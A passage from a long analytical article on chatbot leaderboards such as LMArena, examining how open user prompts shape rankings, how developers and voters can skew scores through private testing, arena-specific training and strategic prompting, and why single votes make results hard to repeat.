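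Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, made a broader comparison. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections, including LMArena's 2025 release, two versions of WildChat and a set of chats that people had shared publicly. After hiding the models' answers and removing giveaways such as the placeholders that replace names, they trained a classifier to identify which collection a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

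In further tests on three of the collections, the classifier's accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. With only the user's first message, accuracy was 68.8%. Putting everything in lower case made almost no difference. The number of turns and words alone gave 38.8%, so the classifier wasn't relying on length.

Matching the topics didn't remove the difference either. Suh and Chang compared WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena and an older demonstration site. They selected conversations so that both sets had the same proportions of subjects, purposes and kinds of follow-up, and similar lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 74.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

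The classifier could be detecting differences in wording, such as politeness, spelling, phrasing or how much background people give. It could also be detecting finer differences in subject that the categories miss, since two sets of prompts about "technology" may concern quite different technology. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that matching an arena's topic shares to those of another collection would leave most of the detectable difference between them.

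Even Arena's own collections differ from each other. The classifier could tell LMSYS-Chat-1M from the 2025 release 77% of the time. The passage of time may not fully explain this, because the older set includes conversations without a vote. When choosing among all seven collections, the classifier assigned 21.8% of conversations to Arena, though only 14.3% came from there. Suh and Chang suggest that Arena's prompts share features with several other sources, which is roughly what one would hope for from a broad mixture.

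Companies' usage reports rarely describe how people word their prompts. Anthropic's June report has one relevant measure, an estimate of the years of schooling needed to understand each prompt. Prompts for recipes or guidance need fewer than ten years on average, and those for academic papers need more than 16. So when the mix of tasks changes, the mix of wordings will usually change too.

### Comparisons in the middle of a chat

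Evaluators can offer comparisons to people who are already chatting instead of inviting them to an arena. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, took this approach in SEAL Showdown. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which users talk to a model of their choice and can switch at any time. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which users can decline before they see any answers. If they accept, they see one answer from the model they were using and one from another model, with the names hidden. The conversation continues from the answer they choose.

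The prompts are more conversational than Arena's appear to be. Most are questions, small talk or requests to write something. Coding makes up 12.4% and reasoning 4%. The coding share may be low partly because Scale's classifier gives each prompt only one category and counts only requests to write code as "coding", so a general question about programming could count as a question instead.

Scale also had a language model rate the difficulty of each prompt from 1 to 5, and most got 3 or lower. A third of Arena's prompts are "hard", but the two results aren't directly comparable because Arena defines difficulty differently, and Scale's level 3 already includes college-level knowledge and ordinary professional work. Most of Arena's prompts could also get 3 or lower on Scale's rating.

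Scale AI has much better information about its users than Arena has published about its own. It verifies them and allows one account each. Their median age is 31, and 58% are between 18 and 34. About 32% are in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. About 60% had taken part in three comparisons or fewer, and 95% of all comparisons came from users who had taken part in fewer than 20. Scale concludes that its users are mainly casual users rather than enthusiasts.

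The users are not a cross-section of the public, however. According to the report, 88.6% have a college degree and more than half have an advanced or professional one, but its appendix defines these groups more loosely. "College" includes people who are still enrolled, and "professional" can mean someone with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. The users are still highly educated, but the figures don't show that most have advanced degrees. Scale took this information from their résumés, which people rarely give a chatbot when they sign up, so many of these users may have had some other connection with the company.

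Showdown also provides a real example of the prompt mix affecting a ranking. Scale compared versions of Claude models that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. The reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts, but there were too few of these to affect the overall ranking. Before Scale adjusted for style and waiting time, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second place. More difficult prompts would presumably have put the reasoning version ahead.

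Comparisons that start from an existing conversation don't always involve everyday prompts. For example, the prompts from Arena's converted Direct sessions are harder and more code-heavy. Showdown's milder mix of prompts probably has more to do with who its users are and what they use the application for than with when the comparison happens.

### Work that public chat misses

Chiang and colleagues warned that prompts from a chat website might not represent those that models receive in specialised fields or commercial products. One obvious reason is privacy, because users of Chatbot Arena had to agree that the site could publish their data, which would discourage anyone from submitting a confidential contract or a patient's records.

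Language models are also used a great deal outside chat. Companies connect their own software to a model through an API, an interface that lets programs send prompts. In early 2026 Anthropic saw rapid growth in API use for sales outreach and monitoring financial markets. Many of these programs presumably insert new data into the same instructions every time, so their ordinary prompts follow a fixed template, unlike the freely worded prompts in an arena.

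People also prompt differently depending on the tool. Anthropic found that when people used Claude's chat or Cowork to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which works more independently, the median session for the same kind of writing had a single human prompt. An arena that collected prompts from only one kind of tool would miss how people prompt the other.

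Specialist arenas cover some of the missing work by collecting comparisons where people do that work. Copilot Arena puts comparisons inside programmers' code editors. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that operate a computer. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users upload their own data and compare two complete analyses. The user picks one of the two models and the site picks the other, but the site hides which model produced each analysis until after the vote.

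Specialist arenas collect far fewer votes. Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 in four months, from 779 users, for 12 models. That is about 340 comparisons per model, which gives a margin of around ±37 points on Arena's scale by the simple calculation in the previous section. A specialist arena may therefore measure something more relevant than the Text leaderboard does, but still be unable to separate the top few models.

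Voters on different arenas may also want different things. *SciArena* (2025) covers scientific questions that models answer from the research literature. Longer answers had a smaller advantage there, with a measured effect of 0.14, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. SciArena's users preferred answers whose citations supported the claims, while Search Arena's users liked having more citations whether or not the citations supported the claims. This could be because SciArena's voters are experts or because its questions call for more care. The arenas differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

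### Agent sessions without battles

Arena responded to the growth of longer tasks with Agent Mode, which lets a model run commands, search the web and create files. In one week around the launch of its Agent Arena leaderboard in June 2026, Arena counted 160,480 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% and debugging it 8.9%. Research accounted for 10.8%, planning and brainstorming for 10.6%, images and video for 10.2% and creating documents for 9.1%. Three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool.

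Few people would want to read two versions of a large software project before voting, so Arena dropped the battle. Each session uses one model, chosen at random, and the original leaderboard combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the user accepted the model's attempts to fix mistakes;
- how quickly the model recovered after a command failed;
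- whether the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

The last two come from the record of what the model did and don't require the user's opinion. In November 2026, Arena updated the leaderboard's signals and definitions, and it now calls the combined score the Agent Arena Index.

For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average across all the models, with each model counting equally. In a battle, both models answer the same prompt, but in Agent Arena one model may get a vague request while another gets a carefully written one. Random assignment makes each model equally likely to get either, so the differences should even out over many sessions, but they add noise that a battle would avoid. Arena can tolerate some noise because it had more than 128,000 sessions in that one week.

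Agent users mostly start by giving the model a whole task instead of asking for advice. After the first response, they take back control far more often than they give the model more freedom. The wording of the first prompt is therefore only the first part of the guidance the model receives.

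## Can developers or voters turn the open prompts to a model's advantage?

Contamination is the leaking of fixed benchmark questions into training data. LMSYS (2024) gave it as the reason for starting another evaluation and offered Chatbot Arena's "continuous stream of new prompts" as the remedy.

How well the remedy works depends on how new the prompts really are and on whether a developer has to see a prompt to prepare for it.

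### How new is a new prompt?

In April 2025 Arena published *How Many User Prompts are New?*, in which Dunlap, Lu and colleagues studied 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. They turned each prompt into an embedding and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7. They chose this cutoff by reading examples and judging when two prompts were the same request. By this measure, roughly 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day.

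The study also reports that 80% of prompts are new, but only after removing prompts that the same user repeated on the same day. Many people vote and then send the same prompt to two more models. The post contradicts itself by giving 65% first as the share of prompts seen before and then as the share not seen before. The second reading fits the other numbers. If 35 of every 100 prompts are repeats and the same user sent 60% of those, removing the same-user repeats leaves 65 new prompts out of 79, or 82%. The 75% figure is more relevant to contamination, since no developer retrains a model between a user's first try and the second.

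Some of the remaining repeats are greetings, which made up 2.1% of the prompts. Others are test questions, such as the one about strawberry, which become more common when a new model appears. The share of new prompts fell sharply in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Fewer than 1% of prompts matched a question in a popular benchmark, so memorising those benchmarks helps a model little on Arena.

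"New" in this study means something closer to a new task than to new wording. The three Lisbon prompts from the first section would probably count as duplicates, whereas a search for identical text would count all three as new. But a prompt can pass the 0.7 test and still resemble prompts the model has trained on. A request for a cheap weekend in Oslo with a teenager differs from the Lisbon request, and a model trained on family trips will be good at both.

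*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a paper critical of Arena, found a similar amount of repetition in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to models from Cohere. Cohere is an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard and employs many of the researchers. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% when near-copies were included using a much stricter cutoff than Arena's.

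The open prompts therefore protect against plain memorisation. If a developer had memorised good answers to December's prompts, most of those answers would have been useless a month later. The limit that Arena has since put on its most frequent prompts further reduces the benefit of memorising.

### Preparing for prompts nobody has sent yet

Fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers, can give a model an advantage even on new prompts, just as practising on old exam papers helps a student with new questions. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside the model that produce all of its answers, so training on one travel request also changes how the model handles others.

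From many thousands of arena prompts, a model can learn which subjects and languages are common and what people usually want when they write tersely. If the examples include votes, it can also learn how long and how chatty voters like answers to be. It might then answer a new prompt, such as "lisbon 3 days me + 6yo, cheap. plan?", with the kind of itinerary voters tend to prefer. In statistical terms, the model has learned the distribution of prompts, meaning how common each kind is, rather than particular prompts.

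Developers can also use the prompts without training on them. Singh and colleagues point out that a company might use arena data only to choose the mix of its other training data, or to generate artificial examples that resemble the arena data. Knowing how common each kind of prompt is also helps a developer see which improvements would raise its rating most. Suppose the developer of model A from the earlier examples can raise its win rate against B on coding prompts from 60% to 70%. If 30% of prompts are about coding, as on Arena in 2025, A gains about 21 rating points. If the share is 4.2%, as on ChatGPT that year, A gains about 3.

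To measure the benefit of training on arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the versions' training data, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

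| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, a relative gain of 112%, and almost three quarters of the increase came from the first 30% of Arena data. MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena and don't carry over to other tasks.

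The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. MMLU is an odd test of the benefits of chat data because it measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model could become much better at planning holidays without scoring higher on it. A set of everyday prompts from WildChat would have been a fairer test. The design also doesn't separate learning what people ask from learning what a good answer looks like, since fine-tuning examples contain both.

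The experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard either. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this objection, because ArenaHard is a static benchmark with no human votes. The change in win rate would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, but only if voters agreed with GPT-4o and all the prompts were like ArenaHard's. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in the usual ways, and it could weaken for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt.

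Still, training on Arena prompts very likely gives a model an advantage on Arena. Whether that advantage is unfair depends on who the model is for. A developer whose customers ask the same kinds of questions as Arena's users has trained on relevant data. For other developers, some of the gain will be useless to their customers, and readers of the leaderboard can't tell how much.

### Who gets to see the prompts

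A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt from that model's battles. According to Singh and colleagues, developers whose models run on someone else's servers could often get only the data Arena published, or had to request a sample of 20% of the battles involving their models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute was mainly over whether models such as Meta's Llama count as open.

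Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. That is reasonable for a free chat service, but it also gives the most data to developers that are already ahead.

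Retired models stop collecting prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles.

Arena deliberately shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models so that they can improve those models, according to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the newer version of its leaderboard policy. Arena also has a financial reason to keep developers happy, because its paid evaluation service for AI companies and other businesses had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

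Singh and colleagues propose limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, which would also limit how much data the developer collects. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* argues that this would leave past advantages in place, and that Arena should release all its data so that everyone can train on it. Full release would make the competition between companies fairer, but it would also make it easier for every developer to train specifically for Arena's users, which could make the leaderboard less informative about other uses.

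### Testing many versions in private

Before a release, a developer can enter several versions of a model on Arena under codenames, compare their scores and choose which one to publish. OpenAI tested GPT-5 this way under the name "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). LMArena (2025) had counted more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for prompts with images.

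A developer who tests several versions of a model on Arena and keeps the one with the highest score may find the version voters prefer, and will also tend to pick one whose score was raised by chance. Only this second effect is a statistical error, and it occurs even if all the versions are identical.

Singh and colleagues showed that luck affects scores by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap. LMArena is right about the noise, but Singh and colleagues' complaint is that a developer can publish the higher of two noisy scores. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also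 overlap slightly, so some of the 38-point difference may be luck too.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer would gain from many versions, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Neither number is safe to quote, and the discrepancy shows how much the result depends on the assumed spread between versions. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will be about 50 points above average when the standard deviation is 27 points. Getting 100 points from 10 versions takes a standard deviation of about 65. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, also argues that the assumed spread determines the whole result.

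LMArena ran its own simulation of identical models and found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because the simple calculation from the second section gives a standard error of about 6 points for 3,000 votes, which should put the luckiest of 50 equal models about 14 points too high. LMArena calls the effect minimal, but 11 points was more than the gap between first and second place on the November 2026 leaderboard.

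The error from luck shrinks as votes arrive. If Arena adds 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000, an error of 11 points falls to between 5 and 6. New votes don't remove the advantage of a version that suits Arena's users, because it will go on suiting them. *Feedback on Figure 7* treats this as a benefit, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. But Singh and colleagues note that the final candidates are often good at different things. The version that wins on Arena's mix of prompts may lose on another mix, so choosing a version by its Arena score can favor Arena's users over everyone else, even if the developer never trains on their prompts.

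Llama 4 is the clearest case of a model built for the arena. Meta's leaderboard entry in April 2025, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the version that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes in *12 posts tagged "lm-arena"*, Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its policy.

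Arena's current policy requires a developer that wants a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can run a new test. Arena marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and most of the effect of luck on scores.

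Arena still lets developers test several versions and gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at a time, suggesting three, but Arena has done neither. The newer policy also no longer mentions system prompts, which a developer could write with arena voters in mind, so their status is somewhat unclear.

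### Voters who choose their prompts

A model's score depends on the mix of prompts, which voters supply. Someone who wants a model to do well could send prompts of a kind it is good at, which would raise its average score even if they voted honestly every time.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, call this strategic prompting. They simulated it on a public set of about 100,000 Arena battles between 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked best and added up to 10,000 battles in that language. Models rose by as much as 15 places, and some changed rank after only 500 added battles. When they grouped prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead, the largest rise was 14 places. When they combined strategic prompting with adding copies of other models to the ranking, the largest rise was 45 places.

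The earlier coding example shows why this is possible. Model A is 14 points behind B when 20% of prompts are about coding. If coding enthusiasts add 10% more battles, all about code, A's overall win rate rises from 48% to 49.1% and it closes about 8 points of the gap. An 8-point gain would move a model up one or two places where scores are spread out, and many more where they are close together. Fleisig and colleagues likewise found that models were easier to move up when the next model was only slightly ahead.

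The simulation's largest rises probably overstate what real voters could do. It inserted copies of existing battles, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. A model's best language out of about 40 will sometimes be one in which it did well by chance, just as the best of 50 private versions is partly lucky. Copying those battles thousands of times preserves the luck, whereas new votes would not.

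The main Text leaderboard also has far more votes than the simulation, 9.2 million compared with 100,000. The number of additions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so 500 in the simulation would correspond to about 46,000 on the Text leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues think Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are more exposed because they have about as many votes as the simulation. They didn't try any of this on a live site.

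Voters can change the mix of prompts by more than this without trying to help any model. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. Any model that was unusually good at Russian gained from the rise in Russian prompts, even if its developer did nothing to cause it.

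Deliberate prompting is hard to detect for the same reason. Dishonest voting can take very few votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that changing under 1% of votes, if well chosen, can replace the top model. But dishonest voting leaves votes that disagree with other people's, while a model's fan who votes honestly on Hungarian poetry looks like any other user who enjoys it. Nothing about these honest votes would trigger Arena's filter for arbitrary voting, and its limit on frequent prompts wouldn't catch prompts that are all different. Arena also invites users in its FAQ to submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

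A site could look for sudden clusters of prompts in one language, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that someone could use almost any category of prompt to favor a model, including categories that are harder to notice. They know of no leaderboard that currently protects against strategic prompting. These prompts can also bias fixed tests that are later built from the arena's data.

As a defense, they propose sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that adding prompts to one group doesn't increase its influence. They also sketch a version of Bradley-Terry that smooths scores across similar prompts, though only in theory. If each language were a group with equal weight, a flood of Hungarian prompts wouldn't increase Hungarian's influence, but Hungarian would always count as much as English, and a few dozen Hungarian votes could matter as much as millions of English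 ones. Weighting languages by how much people use them would avoid that, but the site would first have to decide whose use to count.

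## What can no longer be checked when every user writes their own prompt?

Open prompts make an arena hard to memorise because next month's users will write different prompts. For the same reason, nobody can repeat its measurements. Each battle combines one task, one wording, one voter and one answer from each of two models, and that combination almost never recurs.

Suppose the parent from the first section sends "lisbon 3 days me + 6yo, cheap. plan?" and votes for the left-hand model. Several explanations fit that vote equally well. The left-hand model may be better at travel planning, or it may only be better at understanding hurried notes. The parent may like short answers more than most people do. Or the other model, whose plans vary somewhat each time, may have produced an unusually poor one.

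### One vote per prompt

Only the user who wrote the prompt judges the two answers in a battle, and only once. Many users send the same prompt again after voting, but the site then picks two other models, so the second vote doesn't repeat the first comparison.

One vote per prompt is enough to estimate how often model A beats model B on average, but not how much voters would agree on each prompt. If A wins 60% of the time, every prompt could be close to a toss-up, with 60 of any 100 voters preferring A's answer. Or all voters might agree that A is better on 60% of the prompts and B is better on the other 40%. The log would contain 60 wins and 40 losses per 100 battles in either case, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

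A second vote on each prompt would settle it. If every prompt is a 60–40 toss-up, two voters choose the same answer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If the prompt decides everything, they always agree. For cases in between, the formula is:

agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2V

Here p is A's overall win rate and V is the variance of its win rate across prompts. If two voters agreed 62% of the time, V would be 0.05, and on a typical prompt A's win rate would be about 22 percentage points above or below its average. V matters to anyone choosing a model because if every prompt is a toss-up, either model will do about as well, but if the prompt determines which model wins, they should use A for some jobs and B for others.

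A second vote on the same answers would reveal only how much voters differ. Other effects need other repeats:

| Keep the same | Change | Effect this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Task, wording, both answers | The voter | Differences between voters |
| Task, wording, voter | The answers, by generating new ones | Chance in the models' output |
| Task, voter | The wording | Wording, once several answers per wording have averaged out chance |
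| Voter | The task | Task, wording and chance together |

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a log of 1.8 million Arena votes. They report in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that votes between closely related models were more one-sided than the models' scores predict. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Perhaps similar answers differ in only a few details, which makes the better one easier to spot. Or perhaps voters disagree about some trait that both models share, and that disagreement disappears when the two are compared with each other.

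Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena data can't separate these explanations. They then used language models as judges, because they could control which answers each judge chose between. When they added a third answer from a close relative of one model, it took votes mostly from that relative. The effect was smaller within a single prompt than across all prompts together, and clear for only two of the four judges. Differences between prompts therefore probably explain part of the effect, which nobody could have learned from the vote log.

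### When every model answers every prompt

A static benchmark can avoid most of these problems by giving every prompt to every model, which fills a grid with one row per model and one column per prompt. An arena leaves almost all of that grid empty. The 53 models in LMArena's 2025 release make 1,378 possible pairs, and a typical prompt went to only one pair. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue page for 128,287 arena items, arranges the votes in rows and columns but warns that cells in the same column belong to different prompts.

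A fuller grid also includes several wordings of each task, several judges and several answers from each model. Generalizability theory, a statistical method for analysing such grids, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, then predicts how reliable a score would be with more prompts or more repeats. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the method for language models used as graders. Every model grades every response several times under every grading prompt. The analysis can then distinguish a prompt that makes all the grades harsher from one that changes how the responses rank.

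The same distinction matters when models are being tested, because a wording can change their ranking only if it helps some models more than others. If ten models each answered 50 tasks in three wordings, twice per wording, they would produce 3,000 answers. Two judges who each graded every answer would make 6,000 decisions, far fewer than the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's Text leaderboard.

Fixed prompts and saved answers also let researchers test the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) does this with 500 prompts from a version of ArenaHard, the benchmark that Singh and colleagues used in their Cohere experiment. The study had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers in May and August, and counted how often its decisions changed. It also replaced GPT-4.1 with judges from Anthropic and Google. The prompts and answers stayed the same, so they couldn't explain a different decision, though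 the model behind the name "GPT-4.1" may have changed between May and August.

Some researchers have later had many models answer the same arena prompts, which fills in some of the missing combinations of model and prompt. But they can't easily find out how the person who wrote each prompt would have judged the new answers.

### Experts vote again

Chiang and colleagues, who founded Chatbot Arena, repeated one part of the measurement, the voting. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and asked experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, to vote on the same prompts and answers without seeing the models' names. The experts looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, which is probably longer than most users spend.

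| GPT-4 Turbo against | Users and expert 1 agree | Users and expert 2 agree | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The experts agreed with each other more often than with the users. Chiang and colleagues put this gap at 5 to 10 points and attribute it mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the gap is 12 to 17 points in the battles with Llama and nearly vanishes in the battles with GPT-3.5, where expert 2 agreed with the users more often than with the other expert. The experts' own disagreements came mostly from prompts with no single right answer, where a reasonable person could prefer either response.

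Much of the 73% to 83% agreement could also be due to chance, because GPT-4 Turbo beat its opponents so often. Against Llama, users chose it 81.2% of the time and expert 1 chose it 89.4% of the time. Two people voting at those rates without reading the answers would both pick GPT-4 Turbo 73% of the time and both pick Llama 2% of the time, so they would agree on about 75% of battles. Users and expert 1 agreed on 72.8%. The agreement between users and expert 2 on the GPT-3.5 battles is more convincing, at 83.1% compared with about 71% by chance. These calculations are rough because ties complicate them and the small number of battles leaves a margin of error of at least 7 points.

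The exercise therefore gives limited support to individual votes and better support to the overall result. Users and experts agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was stronger than Llama, but the experts gave it a larger lead, equivalent to between 329 and 370 points on Arena's scale, while the users' votes imply 254. For closely matched models, a small difference between users' and experts' tastes could change which model ranks higher.

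All this concerns voters rather than prompts. The experts read each prompt as the user had typed it and judged the models' existing answers, so their votes can't show whether a clearer wording, or a second attempt by the losing model, would have changed the winner.

### What the author meant

When a user and an expert disagree, the user is sometimes right. A parent who writes "cheap" in a travel prompt knows whether that means a hostel or just no taxis, and how far their six-year-old will walk. An expert who sees only the eight-word prompt has to guess both.

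Evidence from related tasks suggests that outsiders often misjudge what another person thinks or feels. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' own satisfaction with the ratings of three outsiders. In about a third of conversations, the user agreed with the minority of the outsiders rather than the majority. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people and language models tried to identify the emotions in posts whose writers had labeled their own feelings. Agreement with the writers' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45, and the language models did better than the human outsiders on most emotions.

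Neither study involved votes between two chatbots, and identifying someone's feelings is probably harder than understanding a request for a database query. But many arena prompts are vague or personal, and for those the author's knowledge should matter a lot. On factual questions, an expert with a search engine often has the advantage, because people tend to ask about things they don't know and the expert may catch errors that the author can't.

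A prompt writer's advantage over other judges is probably greatest when the prompt is terse, because more of the meaning is missing from the text. This is a problem for studies of wording that give arena prompts to new judges, who would be least reliable on the short, careless prompts that make wording worth studying.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A single vote can reflect a mistake by the user, a meaning only the user knew, or an answer that happened to be worse than the model's usual ones. Thousands of other votes normally outweigh it, but not always near the top of a leaderboard.

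Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Because testing every possible set would take far too long, their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and fits the scores again to confirm the change. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) dropped GPT-4-1106-preview to second place and put GPT-4-0125-preview first. The paper sometimes gives the two models in the opposite order, but both removed votes were losses for the 0125 version, so removing them could only have helped it.

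One user wrote "teach me how to make independent classes in python", and wanted classes that "can be call and install through pip", a tool for installing Python software. GPT-4 gave full instructions with code, but the user preferred Vicuna 13B, a much weaker model whose shorter answer broke off in the middle of a word.

The other prompt asked "name me challenging c++ projects i can add on my cv" and ended "give me creative ideas and dont forget im a student". GPT-4's suggestions included a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine. The user preferred StripedHyena-Nous 7B, which listed projects such as a chatbot and a recommendation system, many of them not specific to C++.

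Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer each time. They reasonably suggest treating the two votes as outliers, and the users may have clicked the wrong button. But the student may instead have found a compiler too ambitious, in which case a clearer request for something manageable might have led GPT-4 to suggest easier projects and win the vote. Each prompt went to one pair of models and one voter, so no one can check this now.

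The calculation did not use the wording of the two prompts, so another loss by the same GPT-4 version to Vicuna would have had the same influence. These two votes were decisive because a strong model lost to very weak ones while its score was almost level with the leader's.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. As the second section explained, the fit makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose GPT-4 had a 90% chance of beating each weak model. Removing one of these losses takes away 0.9 of a predicted win but no actual win, so the model's score has to rise to restore the balance. For a model with 3,000 votes and a win rate of about 70%, removing two such losses raises the score by roughly

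174 × (2 × 0.9) / (3,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5 points

where 174 converts the result to Arena's scale. With numbers like these, two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are within about half a point of each other. For comparison, two copies of the same Cohere model once scored 17 points apart.

Huang and colleagues confirmed that the near-tie mattered. After taking the runner-up out of the data, they had to remove 38 votes, instead of two, to change the leader. When they removed votes at random, the leader stayed in place in 97 of 100 trials with 0.1% of the votes removed, and in 77 of 100 with 1% removed. Removing most pairs of votes would therefore not change the leader. Rankings of NBA basketball teams have the same weakness, since removing 17 of 109,892 games would change the top team.

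Confidence intervals help, because they warn readers not to take a half-point lead seriously. Even so, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place when Huang and colleagues used the intervals to rank them. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for how many decisive votes it takes to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference between two models:

votes needed ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

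It takes about 730 votes to tell two models apart when one wins 56% of the time. It would take about 26,300 for the two leading Gemini models of November 2026, where the predicted win rate is 51%.

Static prompts may reduce this fragility, but the evidence is weak. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader on MT-Bench, which uses 80 fixed questions and expert voters. They suggest that the carefully written questions and skilled voters made the ranking more robust. However, MT-Bench compared only six models, and a near-tie for first place is less likely among so few. Lee reports that MT-Bench has a third less variance between prompts than Arena, and argues that this makes differences between models easier to detect. But in Lee's figures, the typical winning margin was no larger on MT-Bench than on Arena.

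### Did the voters become stricter?

Comparing votes from different years raises the same problem. If people like a model less than they did a year ago, the model, the voters or their prompts may have changed.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried to separate these possibilities in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) by looking for pairs of unchanged models that had been compared repeatedly over many months. They used Arena's vote log from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only "frozen" models (dated versions that developers had promised not to alter, and open models with fixed weights). That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

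Their main measure was the share of votes for "both are bad". They estimated its trend with the equation:

chance of "both are bad" = a starting level for the pair + β × months since May 2023 + prompt controls

Because each pair has its own starting level, β reflects only changes over time within the same pair, so adding many weak new models to the site can't affect it.

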